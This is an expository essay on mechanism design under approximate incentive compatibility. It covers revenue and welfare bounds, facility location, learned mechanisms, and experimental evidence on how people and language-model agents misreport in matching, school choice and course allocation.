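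Conitzer and colleagues use a similar example to show that no method that preserves welfare can have a much better general guarantee. (In their version, customers value the two tickets equally, so the seller could avoid most of the loss by reassigning some customers. The one-cent difference here rules this out.) But the repair loses so much revenue here because it must keep welfare exactly the same. If the seller left the original prices in place and let customers choose, nearly all would take the next cheaper ticket. Welfare would fall by about a cent per customer, and revenue by only about $1.

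Among earlier methods, one that Bei and Huang published in 2011 preserves welfare but can lose all the revenue, as it would for the software company above. Several others, published later, keep the revenue loss small even when there are many types, but may reduce welfare.

### Slack and welfare

The welfare guarantee holds for any ε. So if the designer can charge payments, knows how likely each type is, and needs only Bayesian incentive compatibility, slack cannot raise welfare, because for any rule that allows gains from lying there is an exactly incentive-compatible rule with at least as much welfare.

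This result is unsurprising when the designer can compute the best outcome, because VCG payments then make honesty optimal. It is more informative in cases like the auction that Kothari and colleagues studied, where the slack came from using a fast approximate algorithm. The seller could in principle keep that algorithm's welfare and still make honesty the best policy on average, but would need to know the average outcome for every type, and the number of types may be enormous.

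The method also applies to RegretNet, but the revenue guarantee is often weak. With two bidders, two items and ten equally likely values for each item, each bidder has 100 types, and an expected regret of 0.001 allows a revenue loss of up to 0.2.

### Where the repair fails

RegretNet limits only expected regret. Conitzer and colleagues prove that, if some types are much rarer than others, this does not guarantee that the slack can be removed without a large loss of revenue or some loss of welfare. Suppose half the customers value ticket 1 at $1 and have no use for the others. Nearly all the rest value ticket 3 at $100 and ticket 2 at $99.99. One customer in 100,000 values ticket 2 at $100 and ticket 1 at $99.99. If everyone pays full value for their favourite ticket, only the rare customer can gain by lying, and expected regret is about a tenth of a cent. To keep that customer honest, the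 seller must cut the price of ticket 2 to $1.01, and then the price of ticket 3 to $1.02. Average revenue falls from about $50.50 to $1.01. The seller could avoid almost all of this loss by selling the rare customer ticket 1, but that would lower welfare by one cent per 100,000 customers, and the theorem allows no reduction.

A more serious failure occurs when one person's information affects what something is worth to another. Suppose an expert and a collector each want one of two paintings, and only the expert knows which is better. The collector values the better one at $2,000 and the other at nothing, while the expert values them at $1,010 and $1,000. If the expert names the better painting honestly, the seller can sell it to the collector for $2,000 and the other to the expert for $1,000. The expert could gain $10 by naming the wrong one, because he would then get the better painting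 for $1,000.

To remove that incentive, the rule must ensure that calling a painting the better one does not lower the expert's chance of receiving it. Conitzer and colleagues show that both revenue and welfare must then fall by nearly $500 for at least one of the two possible answers. If each painting is equally likely to be the better one, their condition implies that average welfare cannot exceed $2,005. A slack of $10 is therefore worth about $1,000 in welfare.

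The repaired rule may also not be fully strategyproof: honesty may be optimal only on average, not whatever the others bid. Conitzer and colleagues describe an auction with two bidders and two items, each worth 1 or 2 to each bidder with equal probability. An auction that is truthful only on average can earn 3.1875, but a strategyproof one can earn at most 3.125. A seller who requires strategyproofness therefore loses about 2% of the revenue, however small ε was at the start.

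### How much revenue a small slack brings

Slack can raise revenue even where it cannot raise welfare. *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balseiro, Besbes and Castro, 2021) studies a seller with one item and one buyer. The seller knows the distribution of the buyer's value but not the value itself. If the buyer misreports whenever doing so brings any gain, the seller's best rule is a fixed price. For a value uniform on [0, 1], that price is 0.5 and average revenue is 0.25.

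Now suppose the buyer reports honestly unless lying would gain them more than ε = 0.001. A seller who doesn't use lotteries can sell to anyone who reports at least 0.4995 and charge them the value they report, up to 0.5005. This adds only about 0.0005 to average revenue. In general, the extra revenue without lotteries is proportional to ε.

A seller who uses lotteries can earn much more. Balseiro and colleagues construct a family of rules in which the chance of getting the item rises gradually with the reported value. One such rule for this example gives the buyer a 16% chance at a value of 0.435 and guarantees the item at 0.565 or above. A buyer who reports a lower value pays less but risks not getting the item, so the seller can overcharge by more than ε without letting the buyer gain more than ε from any lie. This rule raises average revenue by about 0.0077, or 3%.

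The extra revenue depends on how sharply revenue falls when a fixed price is slightly wrong. Suppose a price that is off by a small distance d loses revenue in proportion to d^α. To overcharge by h, the seller has to spread the lottery over values up to about h²/(4ε) from the best price. The overcharge brings in revenue proportional to h, while the spread costs an amount proportional to (h²/ε)^α. These are of the same order when

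h = ε^(α/(2α − 1)).

Balseiro and colleagues prove that no rule can do better than this order of magnitude, apart from a possible factor of log(1/ε). For ε = 0.001, the formula gives the following values:

| α | Exponent | ε raised to the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (revenue has nearly a sharp peak) | 0.917 | 0.0018 |
| 1.5 | 0.750 | 0.0056 |
| 2 (revenue has a smooth peak) | 0.667 | 0.0100 |
| 4 (revenue is almost flat near the best price) | 0.571 | 0.0193 |

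These figures leave out a constant that depends on the distribution. The uniform distribution has α = 2, and the gain of 0.0077 is close to the 0.01 in the table.

An older argument, usually credited to Noam Nisan, gives an upper limit with no unknown constant. Take any rule with slack ε, reduce all payments by a fraction δ, and let the buyer choose among the outcomes. Lying gained at most ε before the discount, and a buyer who switches to a cheaper outcome gives up part of the discount. A switch is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the original payment by at most ε/δ. If the original rule earned R, the new one earns at least

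(1 − δ)(R − ε/δ).

The new rule is exactly truthful, so it cannot earn more than 0.25 in the uniform example. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.06, R is therefore at most 0.283. When there is one buyer, the same argument applies to expected regret, because the argument limits the lost payment separately for each type.

Removing the slack from the lottery rule loses at least the extra 0.0077 in revenue, since no exact rule earns more than 0.25. A seller who leaves the slack in place relies on the buyer not to exploit it. If the buyer always told the most profitable lie, the rule would earn about 0.2475, slightly less than the 0.25 earned by a fixed price of 0.5.

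### Why facility location is different

The method of Conitzer and colleagues depends on payments. If a type still wants to lie after all the swaps, the designer lowers the price for that type. A town that places facilities without payments can't take this step.

When three people are known to be at 0, 0 and 1, the cost-minimizing rule makes a fourth person at 0.45 travel 0.45. That person would prefer the outcome for someone at 0.5, for whom the rule builds a facility at 0.5. Someone at 0.5 would not want to swap, so there is no loop. The planner could build at 0.5 in both cases, but this raises the social cost from 0.45 to 0.55 when the fourth person is really at 0.45.

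The method also requires knowing how likely each peak is, and it makes honesty optimal only on average, so it does not guarantee strategyproofness.

### A second rule that punishes lies

Without money, a planner can remove the slack with the occasional second rule of Nissim and colleagues, which makes each person use the facility closest to their reported peak. Suppose a lie gains at most g under the first rule and costs at least γ on average under the second. If the planner uses the second rule with probability q, no lie is profitable as long as (1 − q)g is at most qγ, or

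q/(1 − q) ≥ g/γ.

The exponential mechanism with ε = 0.05 limits g to 0.051. If γ were 0.2, q would have to be at least 0.20, so the planner would ignore the reports at least one time in five when choosing where to build.

In most towns γ would be much smaller. Suppose peaks and facilities can only be at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. One of the second rules that Nissim and colleagues propose picks two neighbouring points at random and builds one facility at the left point and the rest at the right. A person at 0.3 who reports 0.4 loses 0.1 if the rule picks 0.3 and 0.4, and otherwise loses nothing. There are ten pairs, so the average loss is 0.01. With g = 0.051, the planner would have to use this rule 84% of the time.

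To use the second rule only 10% of the time, the planner needs a first rule with g no higher than 0.0011. For two facilities, the earlier bound for the exponential mechanism then guarantees an average excess distance below 0.01 only if there are at least about a million people. The second rule adds about 0.016 to the average distance if people are spread evenly over the eleven points.

Adding the second rule is not a practical fix when the first rule allows large gains. Under the cost-minimizing rule with peaks 0, 0, 0.4 and 1, the third person gains 0.3 by reporting 0.5. The planner would have to use the second rule 97% of the time to make this lie unprofitable. Making the combined rule strategyproof also requires a worst-case limit on g, so a neural network's low expected regret is not enough.

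If peaks can lie anywhere on the line, an agent loses almost nothing by telling a very small lie under the second rule, so Nissim and colleagues can rule out only lies above a certain size. Their n^(−1/3) guarantee takes the smaller lies into account.

The planner must control which facility each person uses and must also be willing to build in a poor place when the second rule comes up, even though it could use the reports to find a better one. If residents expect the planner not to build there, the threat no longer deters them from lying.

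### Exact rules from learned menus

Another approach lets a learned rule violate a different constraint during training. A neural network can learn to set each participant's menu of outcomes and prices from the others' reports alone. If the rule always gives participants the best option on their menu, it is strategyproof throughout training. With several participants, however, their choices may conflict.

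Suppose two bidders want one item, and each bidder's menu offers it for 90% of the other's bid. If they bid $10 and $9.50, the first can buy it for $8.55 and the second for $9, so both want to buy the only item. If each price rises to the other's full bid, only the first bidder wants to buy. GemNet, a neural network that Wang, Jiang and Parkes introduced in 2024, uses this approach for auctions of several items. Its training penalizes menus that would sell the same item twice. After training, an algorithm adjusts the prices until this cannot happen for any bids.

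The repair changes prices, so it doesn't carry over to placing facilities without payments. In that setting, the residents' menus must all lead to the same set of locations. The options so far are to restrict the search to rules known to be exact, as MoulinNet does, or to check candidates and discard those that fail, as Rogowski and Dziubiński do on street networks.

A designer can also use a mechanism with slack only as a benchmark, and adopt a simpler exact rule if that rule does about as well. Noda and Okada (2024), in *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects*, do this for goods such as vaccine appointments, which authorities often give to whoever responds fastest. Responding quickly shows how much a person wants an appointment, but the effort benefits nobody. The alternative is serial dictatorship, where people choose in an order that doesn't depend on their effort.

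One simulation has twice as many people as objects, and each person wants one object. With a single object, the best rule is a version of VCG in which people expend effort instead of paying money. With three or more different objects, serial dictatorship gives people more value than VCG does, after subtracting wasted effort. With six or more, it does almost as well as a mechanism learned by RegretNet. RegretNet's training tolerates some regret, so it could in principle do better than every exact rule. The near tie therefore suggests that a more complicated rule would add little, provided the training came close to the best mechanism.

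Noda and Okada support the simulation with a proof for very large populations. They assume that each person's values for different objects are drawn independently from the same log-concave distribution. Under these assumptions, if ignoring effort is best with a given number of object types, it is also best with more. When people can choose among many different objects, few have a low value for their favourite, so there is less to gain from finding out who wants an object most. Noda and Okada recommend that health authorities register people first, then invite them in small groups to choose from the remaining appointments.

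## Whether people and software act on small gains

The case for allowing small gains from misreporting assumes that people ignore gains below epsilon, while the case for allowing none assumes that people are honest when lying gains them nothing. Experiments and admissions records contradict the simplest version of both assumptions. Many people misreport even when a lie can only hurt them, so a planner needs to know how much more they misreport when a lie can help.

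### Misreporting when honesty is best

Much of the evidence comes from deferred acceptance, a strategyproof way of matching applicants to places. Applicants first apply to their top choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until there are no new rejections. An applicant loses nothing by applying first to a programme that rejects them, because no place is final until the end.

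A version of this procedure assigns American medical graduates to hospital residencies. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, tested 1,714 medical students shortly after they had submitted their real rankings. The students ranked five imaginary programmes, knowing that the best would pay them a $50 gift card, the worst $7.50, and no match $5. The experiment used the same algorithm as the real match, yet 23.3% of the students did not rank all five programmes in order of value. They earned $18.20 on average, against $22.80 for the others. (Misreporting explains only part of the difference, because students with low randomly assigned test scores both earned less and misreported more.)

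Behavior in the experiment seems to be related to behavior in the real match. Among students who admitted misreporting in the real match, 33.0% also misreported in the experiment, compared with 22.6% of the others. *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) reports an earlier survey of graduating students, in which 17% considered their own ranking untruthful and 5% gave strategic reasons. In *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020), 63% of the 140 third-year students surveyed at one medical school said that how competitive they thought they were would at least moderately influence their ranking.

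Researchers usually can't observe true preferences in the field, but Israel's match for graduate psychology programmes let them detect some misreporting, because applicants could rank the same programme with and without funding. Some ranked the unfunded place higher, although the organisers had stressed that honesty was best. *The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures* presents this as direct evidence of misreporting when the stakes are high. An earlier version, *Strategic behavior in a strategy proof environment*, compared such rankings with applicants' survey answers and concluded that surveys underestimate misreporting.

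Supporters of allowing a small gain from misreporting can argue that a planner who accepts a higher social cost to rule out any such gain may still not get truthful reports. Ruling it out also doesn't fully protect less informed participants. In Rees-Jones and Skowronek's experiment, women were eight percentage points more likely to misreport than men, and so lost more.

Supporters of exactness can reply that these mistakes are easier to correct, because "report the truth" is good advice for everyone. Students who got advice from the official match website were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to be truthful. But they had chosen to seek that advice, so the difference may partly reflect which students seek it.

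### When lying can pay

Under the Boston mechanism, which several American cities used to assign pupils to schools, some false rankings bring large gains. Each school first permanently admits as many as it can of the pupils who ranked it first. Pupils who were not admitted are then considered for any seats left at their second choices.

Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one seat each. Ann's first choice is X, where she has the highest priority. Ben prefers X, then Y, then Z, and has the highest priority at Y. Cal prefers Y, then X, then Z. If everyone is honest, Ann gets X and Cal gets Y in the first round, which leaves Ben with Z. If Ben ranks Y first, he gets it and Cal goes to Z. Deferred acceptance would give Ben the seat at Y even if he were honest, because Cal would hold it only provisionally when Ben applied.

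Families who understood the Boston mechanism could therefore gain at the expense of those who didn't. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports that laboratory studies consistently find much more misreporting under it than under deferred acceptance. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022) cites a study of Harvard Business School's course draft, in which students took turns choosing one course at a time. The study found that strong incentives to misreport led to large welfare losses.

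These gains are large and fairly easy to find, so they aren't evidence of what people do when a gain is small or hard to find. Freer and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to testing that. They assigned 324 parents to one of three rules: deferred acceptance; an efficiency-adjusted version of it, which changes some assignments to give pupils schools they prefer; and a rank-minimizing rule. The rank-minimizing rule is the cost-minimizing rule for schools, where the cost is the sum of the ranks that people gave their assigned schools. In each market, 18 people competed for 18 seats at seven schools, with payments from £55 for a person's top school to £2 for the last.

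| | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted | Rank-minimizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents who reported truthfully | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Parents who gained by misreporting | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Parents who lost by misreporting | 13% | 27% | 41% |
| Average rank of assigned school if all are honest | 2.72 | 2.44 | 1.66 |
| Average rank with the actual reports | 2.84 | 2.74 | 2.35 |

Parents misreported about equally often whether or not it could benefit them. With 108 parents per rule, though, each comparison has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Some misreports would have helped under the efficiency-adjusted rule, but nobody found one. Parents who did better on a reasoning test misreported more under every rule, and there is weaker evidence that they tended to get worse schools under the efficiency-adjusted rule. These results support the view that people rarely exploit gains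 that are hard to find.

The planner may not get the promised saving. With honest reports, the rank-minimizing rule would have improved the average rank of parents' assigned schools by 1.06 compared with deferred acceptance. It still improved the average rank by 0.49, but misreporting eliminated more than half of the potential benefit, although far more parents lost by misreporting than gained. A limit on regret would not have prevented this, because it does not stop people from misreporting in ways that hurt themselves.

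### Does the size of the gain matter?

None of these experiments varies the gain from lying while keeping the rule the same, so they don't provide the evidence a planner needs to choose epsilon. Two come close by varying what participants had at stake.

Rees-Jones and Skowronek randomly assigned each student a test score that affected how the imaginary programmes ranked them. Students with high scores had more to lose by misreporting and misreported less often: 14.0% did so in the second-highest tenth of scores, compared with 28.6% in the second-lowest. This suggests that people respond to the size of the incentive, but students with low scores may also have left out the best programmes because they thought they had no chance of getting in.

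Freer and colleagues also ran deferred acceptance with 216 students and halved the payments for half of them. The rate of truthful reporting was 26% at full payment and 18% at half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Halving the payments also halved the cost of a harmful lie, and no lie was profitable at either level.

Experimenters could test this directly with the rule that builds at the average report. They could tell one group of participants which lie helps them most, and vary whether it earns one cent, ten cents or a dollar. A second group would have to find the lie themselves. The first group's choices would show how large a gain people will forgo, and comparing the groups would show how much the difficulty of finding a good lie reduces misreporting. The wording of reports may also matter. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes rules that ask people to state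 their preferences from equivalent rules that use neutral labels. A false report is a lie only under the first kind, so an aversion to lying has no effect under the second.

### A course allocation system that is almost truthful

Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, assigns places on courses with a system that is only approximately strategyproof. Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017), in *Course Match*, describe its use by about 1,700 students choosing among up to 350 courses. According to *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024), several business schools have replaced course auctions with the underlying method, called approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. It works as follows:

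1. Students report how much they value each course.
2. Each student receives a budget of tokens. The budgets are nearly equal, with small random differences that break ties.
3. A computer looks for course prices at which demand roughly matches the number of seats.
4. Each student gets the best schedule they can afford, according to their own report.

If a student can't affect the prices, an honest report gets them the best affordable schedule, and in a large school one student barely affects prices. The method is therefore what Azevedo and Budish call strategyproof in the large. The 2017 paper calls it strategyproof without that qualification. Wharton told students in its *Course Match User Manual* (2020) that nobody would gain an advantage by manipulating the system, and that "your entire focus is on reporting your true preferences".

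Budish and Kessler (2022), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested a course assignment method with Wharton students before the school adopted it. Students rated courses from 0 to 100 and could add or subtract points for pairs of courses. We can't tell from the ratings alone how many students lied, since only the students know their true preferences. The method reduced envy between students, but mistakes in their reports noticeably harmed the results. Honest reporting was difficult, and students found it harder to say how strongly they preferred one course to another than to rank them.

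The theory offers little reassurance at a real school because its guarantee requires far more students than there are possible rankings of schedules, as Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*. They searched for profitable lies by computer, using reports from three business schools and a new, much faster algorithm. For each student, the search raised or lowered the value of one course at a time and kept any change that seemed to help. It then tested the best lies in up to 200 further runs.

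At two of the schools, at most one student could gain under any version of the new algorithm. The table shows the results for the third school, which had about 500 students. "Good information" means a student knows everyone else's report, and "limited information" means they know only which reports are typical.

| Rule | Students who could gain (average gain), good information | Students who could gain (average gain), limited information |
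|---|---|---|
| New algorithm, no limit on envy | 21 (13.5%) | 20 (7.4%) |
| New algorithm, standard limit on envy | 15 (8.5%) | 11 (4.7%) |
| New algorithm, stricter limit on envy | 1 (0.02%) | 0 |
| Harvard's course draft | 107 (23.5%) | 117 (20.7%) |

The algorithm adjusts students' budgets slightly to fill courses exactly, and the limits on envy were meant to stop students from exploiting these adjustments. The standard limit says that a student must not prefer the schedule of anyone below them in a random order. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last seat in a computing course, and Alice is above Bob in the order. Alice likes independent study even more, and it has unlimited places. If she reports this honestly, she doesn't envy Bob when he gets the computing seat and she gets only independent study, so the algorithm may lower her budget and give him the seat. If she falsely ranks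 independent study below computing, she would envy him according to her report, so the algorithm can't do this. She still gets independent study because its price is zero.

This lie never hurts Alice, and she needs almost no information to use it. Budish and colleagues had studied the algorithm for over a year without predicting the lie. The stricter limit excludes courses that nobody has to compete for from the envy check, and it removed nearly all the profitable lies the search could find.

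The case partly supports both sides. The search exposed a weakness before students were known to have used it, and the repair worked. But a method that was strategyproof in the large allowed average gains of 8.5% in a school of 500, which few people would call negligible. The search also covered only simple lies and left out the older algorithm, which was too slow to test. Two of the researchers are directors of the company that sells the system.

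### How small gains add up

Suppose a participant spends F once to find a good lie, and each use of it costs them v in effort or guilt. If the lie gains g per round, works for T rounds, and N people share the cost of finding it, it is worthwhile for each of them when

g > v + F/(TN).

For a single decision by one person, epsilon only has to be below v + F. As T or N grows, the term containing F disappears, and epsilon has to be below v.

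Repetition can make a small gain worth pursuing, because people need to find the lie only once. For example, a mobile library might choose its stop each day from residents' reports, on a street of length 1. If a lie gains a resident 0.0005 a day and finding it takes effort worth 0.1, nobody would bother for a single day, but over 1,000 days the lie gains 0.5. The total distance residents travel also grows with the number of days, so the gain is no larger relative to that distance.

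Someone who lies repeatedly can also have to give up what they prefer each time. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a person who already prefers a sustainable option but behaves less responsibly to get better incentives from a regulator. For example, someone who likes cycling to work might have to keep driving to seem to need a subsidy. People also don't necessarily learn to lie with practice. Freer and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants used efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance for 20 rounds, with full information about one another's preferences, and the rate of truth-telling stayed flat.

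High stakes also make people more likely to act on a small percentage gain, since finding a profitable lie may cost no more when there is more to gain. A lie that saves 0.1% is worth five cents on a $50 purchase and $1 million on a $1 billion contract. A planner should therefore consider the gain in money as well as the percentage, and compare that amount with the cost of finding the lie.

Shared advice increases N. The lie about independent study fits in one sentence, and a student could safely pass it on to the whole class. But advice from peers can be wrong. After Rees-Jones and Skowronek controlled for other factors, advice from other students was not associated with more truthful rankings among the medical students, and much of the advice they described was misguided.

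F falls when the search is automated. Budish and colleagues' algorithm can solve even their largest course allocation problems in under an hour on an ordinary laptop. A student would still have to guess the other reports, but in the table, limited information reduced the gains without eliminating them. Publishing a short, readable rule, as Thach and colleagues recommend, lets outsiders check it for flaws and participants search it for profitable lies.

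### Software agents as participants

A software agent that reports on someone's behalf may feel no guilt and need little effort to calculate, so both v and F could be close to zero. But software doesn't automatically follow its incentives either. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had language models bid for a single item in a sealed-bid auction where honest bidding was optimal. There were three bidders, and the one who should have won valued the item at 90.

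| Model | Best bidder won | Winning bid was truthful | Range of winning bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 75 to 100 |

The smaller model's winning bids were only 0.93 below the true value on average, and some were above it, so they look more like errors than a strategy. These bids did no harm because the winner pays a price set by the other bids, and a bid of 75 was still enough to win. Checking only who won would have missed the difference between the models.

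The study covers two older models and one auction in which lying could not be profitable, so it provides little evidence about whether agents would lie for a small gain. Stronger models can help search for profitable lies. Rogowski and Dziubiński used one to find strategyproof rules, and a participant could ask a similar agent to look for profitable lies instead. A planner who expects such agents should set epsilon as if finding a lie took no effort, unless there is good evidence that the agents will report honestly anyway. Replacing the model behind an agent could change its behaviour, so the planner would have to repeat any test of its honesty after an upgrade.

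### Scoring a rule by how people respond

Scoring a rule by its social cost after people respond, instead of limiting regret, can reverse the verdict on it.

Take the cost-minimizing rule with four facilities and five people. Only the person left without a facility can gain by lying. Let m be the smallest gap between neighbours, which is how far this person travels when honest. Let s be how far they must shift their report to make the rule leave someone else without a facility. The lie pays if s is less than m. The liar then travels s and the other person travels m + s, so the social cost rises from m to

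m + 2s.

If peaks are uniform on [0, 1] and this person always tells the best lie, the average cost per person under the cost-minimizing rule rises from 0.0083 to about 0.0122. The best percentile rule, which is exactly strategyproof, has an average cost of about 0.0167. The cost-minimizing rule therefore does better even with a perfectly informed liar, but its expected regret of 0.0039 exceeds every threshold that Thach and colleagues tried when they varied epsilon.

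This calculation assumes that only one person lies. The person who loses a facility may then lie as well, which could raise the cost further. Whether the cost-minimizing rule keeps its advantage depends on how many people lie and how much they know. To judge this, the designer needs a model of behaviour, which a worst-case limit on regret does not require.

In the hospital simulation that Wang and colleagues built, care teams can exaggerate diagnoses, avoid difficult patients, delay treatment, change their effort and decide which patients get scarce resources. A search for better rules produced one with no exaggeration when its score penalized harmful responses. When the score rewarded profit alone, the measure of exaggeration rose from 0.758 to 0.807. However, the best starting rule already had no exaggeration, so the search mainly reduced the share of patients rejected, from 5.8% to 3.3%.

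The simulated teams follow fixed formulas and don't look for their best response, so a rule that scores well with them might still fail with teams that look for one. A designer can guard against this by scoring each rule under several kinds of behaviour. For a facility rule, these could include honest reports, random mistakes by about a quarter of participants, one well-informed liar, and software agents that all search for the best lie.
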